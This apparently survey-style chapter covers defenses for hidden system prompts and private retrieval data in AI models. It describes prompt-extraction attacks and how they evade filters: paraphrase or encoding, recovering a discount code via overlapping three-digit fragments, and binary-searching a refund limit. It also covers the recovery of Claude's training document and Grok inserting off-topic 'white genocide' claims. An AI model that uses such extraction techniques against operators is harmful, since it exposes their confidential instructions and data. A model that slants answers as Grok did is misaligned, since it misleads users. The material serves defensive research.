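A hundred answers at ε = 10 each add up to a total ε of 1,000. Wu and colleagues' method, MURAG, avoids this by giving each document its own privacy budget instead of adding up ε across all questions. A question uses some of a document's budget only if the document's relevance score is above a fixed threshold. Once a document has used its budget, the system never retrieves it again. If a document can be used for M questions at ε each, the total is Mε, however many questions users ask.

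The system has to fix the threshold in advance so that whether a document qualifies depends only on its own score. If it took the ten best matches instead, adding one document could push out another, and the selection for every question would depend on the whole collection.

In its main experiments, MURAG could use each document for only one question. It answered 100 questions at a total ε of 10 and was usually more accurate than a model without documents. Protecting each answer separately required a total ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy.

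Sun and colleagues tried to use even less of the privacy budget. Their system, SparsePay-RAG, sorts the documents into topics and limits how often it searches each topic. It consults the documents only when the model seems unsure of the next token, and protects only the difference the documents make to that token's probabilities. They compared it with the other methods on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test based on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage answered correctly at each total ε. A dash means the method ran out of budget and failed to answer.

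| Model and method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, each answer protected separately | – | – | 5 | 16 |
| OPT-1.3B, MURAG | 17 | 22 | 39 | 50 |
| OPT-1.3B, SparsePay-RAG | 40 | 42 | 51 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, each answer protected separately | – | – | 12 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MURAG | 63 | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparsePay-RAG | 83 | 82 | 85 | 85 |

OPT-1.3B scored 31% without documents and 60% with unprotected documents, while Llama scored 79% and 85%. MURAG at ε = 10 therefore helped the weaker model but not the stronger one. The test is also a poor measure of how well a strong model can use private facts, since Llama could answer most of the questions without the documents. On the medical conversations, SparsePay-RAG at ε = 1 reduced the AUC of the 30-question test from 0.717 to 0.503.

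MURAG works best when questions concern different documents. Zhang calculates that if a document can serve only one question and is relevant to 1% of them, it has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions. If it is relevant to a quarter of them, its chance falls below even after three. A shop whose customers all ask about the same faulty kettle would soon have no usable documents left about it, and a malicious user could cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues suggest saving earlier answers and using them as documents, which causes no further privacy loss because those answers are already private.

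### Rewriting the collection once

Mori and colleagues use the whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. Their method, DP-SynRAG, groups documents by noisy counts of their keywords, then has a model write a new text for each group. The model chooses each token by combining its scores for the group's documents, with a limit on how much any one document can contribute. The assistant searches only these new texts, so further questions reveal nothing more about the originals than the texts do.

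They used 1,000 questions about the fictitious diseases to compare this with DP-RAG, a method that adds randomness to each answer. Without documents, the models scored 0%, because they could not have learned about these diseases in training.

| Model | No protection | DP-SynRAG, total ε = 10 | DP-RAG, total ε ≈ 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 87.0% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.2% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
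| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 61.3% | 48.9% |

DP-SynRAG also reduced leaked names to an average of at most 2.4 in the 1,000 ordinary questions and 1.25 in the 100 targeted ones. But the operator has to rewrite the affected texts whenever the records change, and users can't learn anything that the rewriting left out.

### Auditing with canaries

*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the proven limit on what any attacker could learn with what one attacker learned in an experiment. The experiment used a *canary*, a distinctive record that serves only to reveal leaks. In each run, the researchers tossed a coin to decide whether to replace one private example with the canary. They then asked a question designed to produce a different answer if the canary was there, and guessed from the output whether it was.

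The canaries included random strings of letters and digits, rare words, and false statements about the world. Random strings worked well on most models. An accuracy of 50% in guessing whether a canary was present means the test found no leak, and 100% means the canary's presence leaked completely.

The error rates also give a minimum value for ε. If a test detects the canary in a share t of the runs that contain it, and gives a false alarm in a share f of the others, then ε (with δ = 0) must be at least the larger of

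ln(t/f) and ln((1 − f)/(1 − t)).

For example, a test that detects 90% of canaries with a 10% false-alarm rate shows that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the operator had promised ε = 1, there would be an error in the proof or the program.

Choi and colleagues audited noisy voting and a similar method for longer texts, which averages the embeddings of several answers and adds noise. Measured leakage rose with the proven ε but leveled off well below the proven limit. When all the examples were in one group, the measured and proven values were close. With more groups, the measured value stayed low even without noise. Only one group contains the canary, so ordinary variation among the other groups' answers probably helps hide it.

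The gap doesn't show that the lower figure is safe to rely on, because a better attack could raise it. Zhang makes the same point about tests for whether a document is present. At ε = 10, the definition allows an AUC of up to 0.99995, while published attacks on two protected systems reached only 0.45 to 0.53. Even at ε = 1, the limit is 0.73. The low scores are evidence only about those attacks on those collections, and the proof guarantees much less protection than they suggest.

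Defenses with no proof did much worse in the audit. Choi and colleagues tested two sets of confidentiality instructions based on winning entries in the SaTML contest, and a third defense in which GPT-5 blocked replies that disclosed sensitive information. The GPT-5 filter stopped a standard attack that asked for private content. None of the three stopped the canary test, which showed full leakage on every model. The test relied only on a change in a harmless-looking label, so the replies contained nothing that GPT-5 could recognize as private.

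Noisy voting also reduced accuracy. Most of the benefit of the examples returned at a small measured ε, around 0.4, but some loss remained even without noise because no group contains all the examples.

### What counts as one record

Differential privacy hides one record among many, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. The retrieval methods above count each document as one record. If a patient has 20 documents, a guarantee of ε = 10 per document weakens to ε = 200 for the patient under the general rule Zhang gives. δ, which allows for exceptions to this bound, grows even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴ per document, a patient with two documents has a δ of about 2.2, and there is no guarantee once δ reaches 1.

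Protecting each document individually does not protect facts that many documents share. If 200 staff emails mention the plan to close the Denver store, deleting any one of them hardly changes the assistant's answers, so a system can protect every email and still reveal the closure.

Conversely, the system can't reliably use a fact that appears in only a few documents. On Mori and colleagues' medical questions, DP-SynRAG with Phi-4-mini answered 79% correctly when more than 150 records mentioned the right disease, 26% when 30 to 60 did, and under 1% when fewer than 30 did. They regard this as unavoidable, since reliable answers about a rare disease would reveal that somebody has it.

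In the extreme case, the shop treats its whole system prompt as a single record, so the guarantee must hold between any two prompts, including the real one and an empty one. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop will refund a $140 kettle, and the assistant says yes 1% of the time without instructions and 99% of the time with the $150 limit in its prompt. The prompt makes "yes" 99 times as likely, so e^ε must be at least 99, and ε must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6, for one answer. By basic composition, ten such answers would need a budget of about 46.

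Suppose the shop insists on a small ε. At ε = 1, the prompt can raise the chance of "yes" from 1% to at most 2.7%, and at ε = 0.1 to at most 1.1%. If a budget of 1 has to cover 100 answers equally, each gets 0.01, and the chance can rise only to 1.01%. The limit would stay secret only because the prompt had almost no effect on the answers. The assistant would reject nearly every valid claim, as it would with no prompt, and would treat claims almost the same way whether the limit was $150 or $950.

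The definition also rules out assistants that regularly quote the documents they use. Zhang points out that a system can't display a document that has been removed from its collection. Since the probability of showing it is then zero, the definition allows a probability of at most δ when the document is present, whatever the value of ε.

### Access checks before retrieval

Only the customer who placed an order should get exact answers about it. The shop can do this without adding noise by attaching to each document a list of who may read it. When a customer signs in and asks a question, software outside the model first limits the search to documents that customer may read. It then ranks them and copies the best matches into the context.

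Suppose Ann asks whether Bob has complained. The search covers the same documents whether or not Bob's complaint exists, so every possible answer has the same probability in both cases. For Bob's complaint and a user who isn't allowed to read it, this is differential privacy with ε = 0. The ε values add across questions, so the total stays at zero for any number of questions, in any order. Opening ten accounts doesn't help Ann unless one of them has permission to read Bob's documents.

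The system has to check permissions before it ranks the documents. If it picked the ten best matches from the whole collection and then removed the ones Ann may not read, she might notice that a question about damaged kettles produced only seven sources and infer that three hidden documents had matched. Telling the model not to discuss Bob's complaint with Ann would be weaker still, because the complaint would already be in the context.

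The software must also search with Ann's permissions. If it uses the assistant's permissions, which may cover every customer, Ann only has to get the assistant to search for another customer's records. Customer data can also bypass the check through saved answers written for staff, or through a model the shop trained on its customer file.

Access checks can't protect the refund limit, because the assistant has to apply it to everyone's claims. They also aren't enough for a regional manager who is allowed to see totals but not individual refunds. The totals depend on those refunds, so the shop still needs to add noise to the totals or limit which ones it releases.

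## Checking answers and watching sequences of queries, 2024–2026

When access checks can't protect a secret, the operator can put software between the model and the customer to check each question before it reaches the model or each answer before it reaches the customer.

### Filters that look for the secret's wording

The simplest check compares each answer with the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues studied a filter that returns an empty reply if the answer shares five words in a row with the hidden prompt. An attacker can get past it by having the model translate or reword the prompt. An attacker who obtains four words at a time can also collect a 400-word prompt in 100 answers without triggering the filter.

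In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) tried 193 known attack requests on 264 combinations of model and prompt. The five-word filter protected only 42.8% of those combinations. It did worse with larger models, which are better at following requests to disguise the text. On prompts that assign the model a role, the attacks recovered the meaning of at least one sentence in 30% of cases with a 3.8-billion-parameter model and 95% with a 70-billion-parameter model. The filter also blocked legitimate answers. When the prompt contained worked arithmetic examples, one model solved only 5% as many problems with the filter as without it, probably because its solutions repeated phrases from the examples.

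Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets in a prompt and had a second model revise its attacks for up to 500 rounds. Confidentiality instructions and filters on incoming messages all failed within 277 rounds, but the filter that blocked replies containing pieces of the prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

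Deep and colleagues' scoring method almost guaranteed this result. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, and the filter checked for the same kinds of text. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrases, encoded text and secrets spelled out one character at a time. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can reliably stop exact copies, which helps protect a discount code, but the model could still reveal the code in a form the filter misses.

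A stricter filter can even make the code easier to find. Suppose the online shop's code is 482917, and the filter blocks any reply containing three consecutive digits of it. An attacker has the assistant repeat every three-digit number, one per message. Only the replies with 482, 829, 291 and 917 are blocked, and these overlap to give the whole code. That takes 1,000 messages, whereas testing complete codes would take half a million on average. The filter doesn't protect the refund limit, because a reply approving a claim doesn't contain the limit.

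### PromptKeeper's statistical test

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, replaced word matching with a test of how strongly an answer depends on the prompt. As the model writes an answer of n tokens r₁, …, r₍n₎ to a question q with the hidden prompt p, it gives each token a probability. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ln Pr[rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, r₍i−1₎].

A higher M means the answer was easier to predict from the prompt and question. An answer that recites the prompt should score high, because the model is copying text it already has.

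Before launch, the operator measures M for two sets of answers. The model writes the first set with the prompt, and the second without it, in reply to questions unrelated to the prompt. For each new answer, PromptKeeper divides the probability density of its M in the first set by the density in the second. It releases the answer if this ratio is below a cutoff, chosen so that only a fraction α of the first set would pass. Jiang and colleagues usually set α at 5%.

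For example, suppose M follows a bell curve in both sets, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an average of −0.4 with the prompt and −1.0 without it. PromptKeeper then releases answers with M below −0.73, which include 5% of those generated with the prompt and 91% of those generated without it. If the standard deviation is 0.4 in both sets, the cutoff moves to −1.06, and PromptKeeper rejects 56% of the answers generated without the prompt, although they reveal nothing about it.

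The first set consists of answers to real questions, so the test treats an ordinary answer that follows the prompt as a leak, which in theory it is. But with α at 5%, PromptKeeper should reject about 95% of answers like those in the first set, the answers the operator wrote the prompt to produce.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report a good balance between secrecy and following the prompt, based on ratings by GPT-4. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a worse trade-off. They tested seven defenses on three models, using 50 prompts, 200 attack requests per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10. The table shows the range of average scores across the three models. Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec replace the prompt's text with learned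 numbers.

| Defense | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Four defenses that add text to the prompt | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Prompt Obfuscation (two models) | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 |
| SysVec | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |

PromptKeeper leaked much less than the added text on two models but about as much on Llama 3.1. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the variety of the questions. Harmless answers to open-ended questions vary more than the test assumes, so PromptKeeper rejects many of them, as in the second half of the example above.

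In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3.1, direct requests for 79 real chatbot prompts produced text with an average similarity of 91.0 to the originals when PromptKeeper was not used. With PromptKeeper, the average fell to 73.1, about the same as the 73.2 measured when the model had no prompt to leak. PromptKeeper therefore removed nearly everything that these requests could obtain. The no-prompt result also confirms that a similarity score in the seventies can mean that nothing leaked.

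PromptKeeper did less well against output2prompt, which reconstructs prompts from ordinary answers. On Mistral 7B, it lowered BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, from 8.0 to 5.3. The score with no prompt was 1.8, so some information was still getting through.

PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide. If the context changes with each question, as in retrieval-augmented generation, the operator has to measure the two sets again for each new context or find a way to approximate them.

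### Hidden refusals

When an answer fails the test, PromptKeeper generates another one using a dummy prompt, which has the same length as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. Jiang and colleagues chose this over a refusal because refusals can leak information about the prompt. They showed this with an email assistant whose hidden prompt limited drafts to 100 words. The attacker asked it to repeat sentences stating different limits, from 20 to 200 words. When PromptKeeper blocked failed answers, the replies disappeared only for limits near 100, which pointed to the real one. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every sentence, so the attacker learned nothing from the replies.

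PromptKeeper decides which answers to replace based on the hidden prompt and an answer the user never sees, so users can't predict its decisions as they could predict a simulatable auditor's refusals. The prompt therefore stays secret only if users can't tell which answers PromptKeeper has replaced.

The replacement is convincing in the email example because almost any assistant will repeat a sentence. A replacement is harder to disguise when the prompt changes what the assistant should do. If a customer asks about a $140 refund and PromptKeeper rejects the answer, the replacement comes from a general assistant that doesn't know the shop's policy. A customer who notices the difference learns that the original answer depended on the prompt, and the general assistant may promise a refund that the shop won't pay.

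If PromptKeeper releases the original answer, the customer has one of the ten answers needed to find the refund limit. PromptKeeper tests each answer separately, so it does not check what the ten reveal together. Trackers exploited the same weakness in rules on query-set size.

### A prompt that works alike but reads differently

ProxyPrompt leaves answers alone and replaces the prompt. A model normally converts each token of its prompt into an embedding before processing it. An operator who runs the model can skip the text and supply embeddings directly, including ones that don't correspond to any token. Zhuang and colleagues start with the embeddings of random tokens and adjust them to minimize the sum of two errors:

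1. the average difference between the model's answers with the proxy and with the original prompt, over a set of ordinary questions
2. the difference between the model's reply to a request for its instructions and an unrelated decoy sentence.

They used 100 ordinary questions per prompt, 20 of them to choose the best version. During this training they also told the model to reveal its instructions if asked, so that it would learn to give the decoy even when it complied with such a request.

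ProxyPrompt protected 94.7% of the 264 combinations from the same 193 requests. The 14 failures revealed only the general purpose of a prompt, such as judging whether a review was positive. Without the second error term, protection fell to 81%. The models did nearly as well with the proxy as with the original prompt on most tasks, and they never did more than 7% worse.

This doesn't protect what the answers reveal. If the proxy reproduced the original's answers perfectly, any attack using only ordinary answers would work equally well against it. An attacker could still find the refund limit with ten questions. A rival could collect the assistant's answers and train another model to imitate them, or use output2prompt to turn them back into readable instructions. Either method would give the rival a working copy of the assistant without access to the proxy.

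Zhuang and colleagues exclude such an attacker by assuming that outsiders don't have the ordinary questions the prompt was written for. That assumption is unrealistic for the shop, where any customer can ask about refunds. In their closest test, GPT-4.1-mini tried for ten rounds to infer an image assistant's prompt, beginning with general questions about what the assistant did. It recovered no sentence of the prompt, but the test covered only one assistant and didn't measure how well the attacker could copy the assistant's behavior.

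An imperfect copy may protect some facts by losing them. If no training question involves the discount code, training does little to preserve it in the proxy, and the assistant may then reject customers who have the real code. The shop would also need training questions about claims just above and below $150 to keep the limit in the right place. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low usefulness of Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec, which also learn from a limited set of examples. Their method, AREA, keeps the prompt as text and adds learned numbers after the confidentiality instruction to increase the model's attention to it. They report that AREA leaks about as little as those two methods and is on average 33% more useful.

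### AdvGuard and the history of a session

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the history of a conversation, as an auditor does. It keeps a separate history for each *session*, which is one user's series of queries. It examines only the user's queries, so an operator can put it in front of any model.

First, a small language model trained on known attacks scores each query's risk from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks queries that score above 0.8. This catches queries that openly ask for the prompt.

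AdvGuard then adds each remaining query to a graph. It uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their similarity is above a threshold. To set this threshold, Nayan and colleagues measured the similarity of each of 10,000 harmless queries to its second-closest neighbor and chose the value that 80% fell below. An attacker who keeps rewording a request therefore tends to create a growing group of linked queries, while unrelated questions stay separate.

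A group's score is the sum of the similarities on its links. Once a group contains 30 queries, AdvGuard uses a standard outlier test to check whether the group's score is unusually high. It repeats the check every ten queries.

Someone editing a letter also sends many similar requests, so a high score alone isn't enough to identify an attack. AdvGuard therefore uses a classifier that considers how the queries are linked. Suppose five queries have four links, each with a similarity of 0.7. The score is 2.8 whether each query rewords the one before it, forming a chain, or all four later queries reword the first, forming a star. AdvGuard converts each link into a point and connects two points if their links share a query. The chain then has three connections and the star has six. A graph convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points, uses this pattern to classify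 the group. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attacks into five collections of harmless questions, with one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard 2, which judges each query separately, detected only about 35% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attacker trained by trial and error.

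They also put AdvGuard between four models and two attackers that adapted to the replies. The table shows the range across models of how often each attacker got a reply containing the complete prompt. The *PLeak* requests are the computer-written ones from Hui and colleagues.

| Defense | PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Output filter | 0.09–0.29 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.14 |
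| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.09 |

PromptKeeper did slightly better than AdvGuard but needs the hidden prompt and the model's probabilities. AdvGuard needs neither and adds an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

AdvGuard's graph is useful only against long attacks. Finding the refund limit takes ten questions, and finding the discount code can take 20, so neither attack would reach the graph's minimum of 30. Many direct requests succeed sooner. The first detector would still examine these queries, but a question about a $257 refund doesn't mention hidden instructions and looks like any other customer's.

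AdvGuard also misses attacks split across accounts, although Nayan and colleagues argue that splitting an attack makes it less efficient. Because AdvGuard doesn't examine the answers, it can't detect whether the prompt has already leaked. Nayan and colleagues state that lower measured leakage doesn't prove confidentiality.

### False alarms

Attacks made up a tenth of the queries in the mixed tests but are probably much rarer on a real service. If one query in 10,000 were part of an attack, and AdvGuard caught all of these but also flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 340 false alarms for each attack query. Only 0.3% of its alarms would be genuine, compared with 77% at the same error rate if one query in ten were part of an attack, as in the tests.

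Nayan and colleagues define the 3.4% as the share of harmless queries that AdvGuard flags. They don't give the share of harmless sessions affected, which depends on how the false alarms cluster. In sessions of 40 queries, a rate of 3.4% means an average of 1.4 false alarms per session. If AdvGuard flags every query in a few sessions and none in the rest, it affects 3.4% of harmless sessions. With one attacker in 10,000 sessions, that is about 340 honest customers for each attacker. If the alarms are spread evenly, nearly every customer has a query blocked.

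Most of the mixed tests had false positive rates below 1%, and several had no false positives. A rate of 0.1% would produce only ten false alarms per attack query. The highest rates in those tests came from school arithmetic problems, which tend to resemble one another. Refund questions also tend to be alike, so the shop should measure the false positive rate on its own customers before letting AdvGuard block anyone.

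### A limit on leakage over many answers

Neither PromptKeeper nor AdvGuard limits how much an attacker can learn in total. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines such a limit, called *information censorship*. The paper is about dangerous knowledge, which an attacker can assemble by combining the answers to harmless-looking questions, but the mathematics also applies to a hidden prompt.

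Let A be the set of answers to a forbidden question that the attacker must not become confident in. Let p(a) be the attacker's initial belief that a is the correct answer, and p(a | h) the belief after a history h of k questions and replies. The leakage is

Σ₍a∈A₎ p(a | h) log₂ [p(a | h) / p(a)].

The first factor gives more weight to answers that the attacker ends up believing. Raising a belief from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits, while raising one from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03, although both beliefs grow ninefold. A defense satisfies information censorship if the expected leakage is at most ε bits for every choice of k questions and every attacker under consideration. This ε is not the privacy budget used in differential privacy.

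Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound based on single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε by itself, then k answers leak at most

kε + D,

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is known. D is zero if the secret alone determines every answer. It can be large in a tracker attack. The total refunds for all 41 Denver customers and for the 40 who never complained each reveal little about the remaining customer's $85. But given that refund, either total determines the other, so D is large and the two answers together reveal the secret.

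Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defense that satisfies the limit for single answers. It releases the model's answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and otherwise returns an empty reply. L is the largest expected leakage from any single question. Since chance alone decides, with the same odds for every question, an empty reply reveals nothing about the secret. In this respect the defense is as safe as a simulatable auditor.

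This protection makes the assistant much less useful. A customer might persuade the assistant to state the 20-bit discount code in one answer, so L is 20. If the shop sets ε at 0.1, the assistant can answer only one question in 200. Glukhov and colleagues prove that its expected usefulness falls by the same factor, assuming that empty replies are useless.

Even then, ε limits only the average leakage. An attacker who asks for the code once has a 0.5% chance of getting all of it, and one who asks 200 times has a 63% chance. The bound for 200 questions is 20 bits, the whole code. The shop would also have to know L, which means finding the most revealing question anyone could ask, and nobody has a practical way to do this for a language model.

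Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general result, that censoring information limits what honest users can learn, whichever defense the operator uses. The information an honest user gains from an answer is at most ε plus two other amounts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer to the user's question even if the forbidden answer were known. The second is the information that makes an attacker more confident in answers outside A.

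Suppose the shop treats every possible refund limit as forbidden knowledge, and a customer asks whether a $140 claim qualifies. Knowing the limit would leave no uncertainty about the answer, and there are no answers outside A, so both extra amounts are zero and the customer can learn at most ε bits. A clear yes or no can reveal a whole bit, so a small ε rules out such an answer.

The theorem's restriction doesn't apply to a question about opening hours, because knowing the refund limit doesn't help answer it. The random defense would still withhold that answer as often as any other. An operator who could reliably recognize questions unrelated to the secret could answer them all.

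## Hidden safety specifications and the case for publishing them, 2024–2026

A *safety specification* is a set of written rules about what a model should refuse, allow or flag. Developers can put these rules in the system prompt or train the model to follow them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most developers keep their system prompts confidential, partly to stop users from identifying the safety rules and getting around them.

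This worry is reasonable when a rule has an exception that depends on something the assistant can't check. Suppose the online shop normally asks for a photograph of a broken mug but doesn't if the mug was a gift. Anyone who learns of the exception can avoid sending a photograph by saying the mug was a gift. Developers also hide the questions they use to test models, because a model trained on those questions can score better without behaving any better elsewhere.

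### Decisions as examples

When the shop's assistant refers a $257 claim to staff, the customer learns how the hidden rule treats one case. In machine learning, a case paired with its correct decision is called a *labeled example*, and models are usually trained on such examples. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes copying a model through its answers as a kind of learning in which the copied model supplies the labels. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) adds that any learning method that makes up its own questions can be used to copy a model this way.

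In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) calculated how many questions this kind of learning takes. The learner starts with a list of possible rules, each covering a set of cases, and has to find the right one. In a *membership query*, the learner names a case and is told whether the right rule covers it. Each answer is one bit, so finding the right rule among 1,024 takes at least ten queries in the worst case.

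Finding the refund limit takes only that minimum, because a claim in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of the possible limits. Other rules take far more queries to find. Suppose the shop sells 1,024 products and requires a receipt for refunds on all but one, which it knows to be faulty. If a customer asks about the products one by one, each answer that a receipt is required rules out only that product. In the worst case, two products remain after 1,022 such answers, and the customer needs one more query. Angluin proved that no order of questions can avoid this worst case, in which identifying the correct rule among N such possibilities takes N − 1 queries.

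The table compares four hidden rules, each with 1,024 possible versions.

| Hidden rule | Decisions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A refund limit between $1 and $1,024 | 10 |
| Which of ten departments accept returns | 10 |
| The one product in 1,024 that needs no receipt | 1,023 |
| A combination of ten yes-or-no details that a claim must match exactly | 1,023 |

All four rules hold ten bits, and Fano's bound gives the same minimum for each. They differ in how evenly a question can divide the remaining possibilities. Knowing the rest of the shop's policy doesn't help the customer find the faulty product. Angluin's proof gives the same count when all the possible rules share a known part and differ only in one hidden exception.

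### Questions about more than one case

The figure of 1,023 assumes that the assistant discusses only one product at a time. If it will say whether a group of products includes the exempt one, the customer can start with a group of 512, halve the list with each question, and find the product in ten questions.

A customer might also ask, "So every product needs a receipt?" A helpful assistant would name one that doesn't. Angluin calls this an *equivalence query*. The learner proposes a complete rule and receives either confirmation or a case that the rule gets wrong.

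If the learner can propose any rule, ten of these corrections are enough to identify the right one in any list of 1,024. The learner proposes deciding each case by a majority vote of the rules still on the list. If the proposal gets a case wrong, at least half of those rules got it wrong too, so the learner can cross them off. An assistant that corrects customers' summaries of its policy therefore reveals much more than one that only decides claims.

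Some attackers don't need to recover the whole rule. Angluin also discusses a looser standard, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, that allows a learner to be wrong on a small share of the cases that come up. If a rival's copy of the shop's assistant always asks for a receipt, it will be correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 products.

The more often the exception applies, the sooner people are likely to notice it by accident. If 1% of refund questions concern the faulty product, someone who reads 300 such conversations has a 95% chance of seeing the exception at least once. If only one refund question in a million concerns that product, the chance is 0.03%.

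A model's behavior quickly reveals numerical limits and rules that affect a large share of cases, but it reveals little about a rule that applies only to one rare case or an unusual combination of details. The model may still state such a rule when asked, as Zheng and colleagues found with hidden instructions in coding agents.

In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison found that Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). When he asked about the tool, Claude described the conditions for using it, including several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. To learn these conditions from Claude's behavior, a user would have had to abuse it at length, probably more than once. Claude said the conditions came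 from extra instructions that follow the published prompt. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial parts out of the published version, although the evidence was Claude's own account.

### Hiding the text of a program

Cryptographers have studied whether someone can hand over a working program without revealing how it works. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it produces the same outputs but nobody can make sense of the code. Ideally, having the code would be no more useful than querying the program and reading its answers.

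Even a perfect obfuscator wouldn't protect the refund limit. After ten queries, a customer can write a one-line program that approves claims up to $150, with the limit stated openly in its code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that a program learned this way already counts as a perfect obfuscation of the original, since it contains nothing that queries wouldn't reveal.

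The main result is that no obfuscator can reach the ideal for every program. The proof uses two long random strings, a and b. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as input and outputs 1 if that program turns a into b.

Someone who can only send queries has practically no chance of guessing a, and so can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code of both C and D can run D on C and get 1, whereas running D on the all-zeros program would almost certainly give 0. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambles the code, because the scrambled programs must still do what the originals did. The code therefore reveals something that queries don't. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into one program to show that the problem also affects single programs.

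Program C is a rule that applies to only one input, like the shop's discount code. The code is hard to find if the shop runs the rule on its own server, because customers can only send queries. But if the shop puts the rule in an app on customers' phones, it can't assume an obfuscator will hide the code. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their example is contrived, and cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate some narrower families of programs under strong assumptions. Still, no obfuscator can hide what users can learn by sending queries, and the same limit applies to ProxyPrompt's unreadable version of a prompt.

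### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 Richard Weiss recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character, values and intended behavior, although the document was not in Claude's context. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) relays his account. Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release, and some replies included a section called "soul_overview". He knew that Claude models sometimes invented parts of their prompts, so he generated one of the replies ten more times. The only difference he found was a missing remark in parentheses.

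Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were faithful to the original.

The document was in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its recovery is not evidence of how easily models leak their prompts. A developer can delete a sentence from a system prompt in a minute, but has no comparably simple way to remove a document from the weights.

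The episode shows that a developer can't make a specification secret just by moving it from the prompt into training. Ten answers with nearly identical wording are much stronger evidence of a stored text than the similarity score of 0.7 that JustAsk required, because a model that makes up a long passage usually words it differently each time. They would be weaker evidence at temperature zero, when a model would repeat an invented passage too. As with JustAsk, agreement alone can't show whether a text comes from the context or from training, but in this case the developer settled the question.

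Anthropic released the full document, now called a constitution, in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference between 14,000 and 35,000 tokens doesn't show how much Weiss missed.

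### The case for publication

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts from then on so the public could comment on every change.

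In *Make The Prompt Public*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the incident to argue for wider disclosure. If a prompt is public, nobody can quietly use it to slant a model's answers. The group wants companies to publish their specifications too, because a more patient company could train the slant into the model without putting it in the prompt.

Angluin's results strengthen this argument. The instruction to Grok affected answers on many subjects, so users soon noticed it. They could easily miss an instruction that changed only the answers to rare questions about one politician. Users therefore learn the most from publication of the rules they are least likely to discover themselves. However, secrecy also protects those rules best, so a developer with a good reason to hide one loses the most by publishing it.

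The AI Futures Project accepts one exception. Companies could black out a list of especially dangerous techniques that the model must not explain, if they gave a reason and had outside experts confirm that the hidden part contained nothing else. But blacking out the public copy doesn't protect the list if it stays in the model's context, where a user can ask for it.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. OpenAI did not, although it had published a specification of how its models should behave. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI safety and security must supply a report on each model that includes its system prompt, the principles it should follow, and the topics it should refuse.

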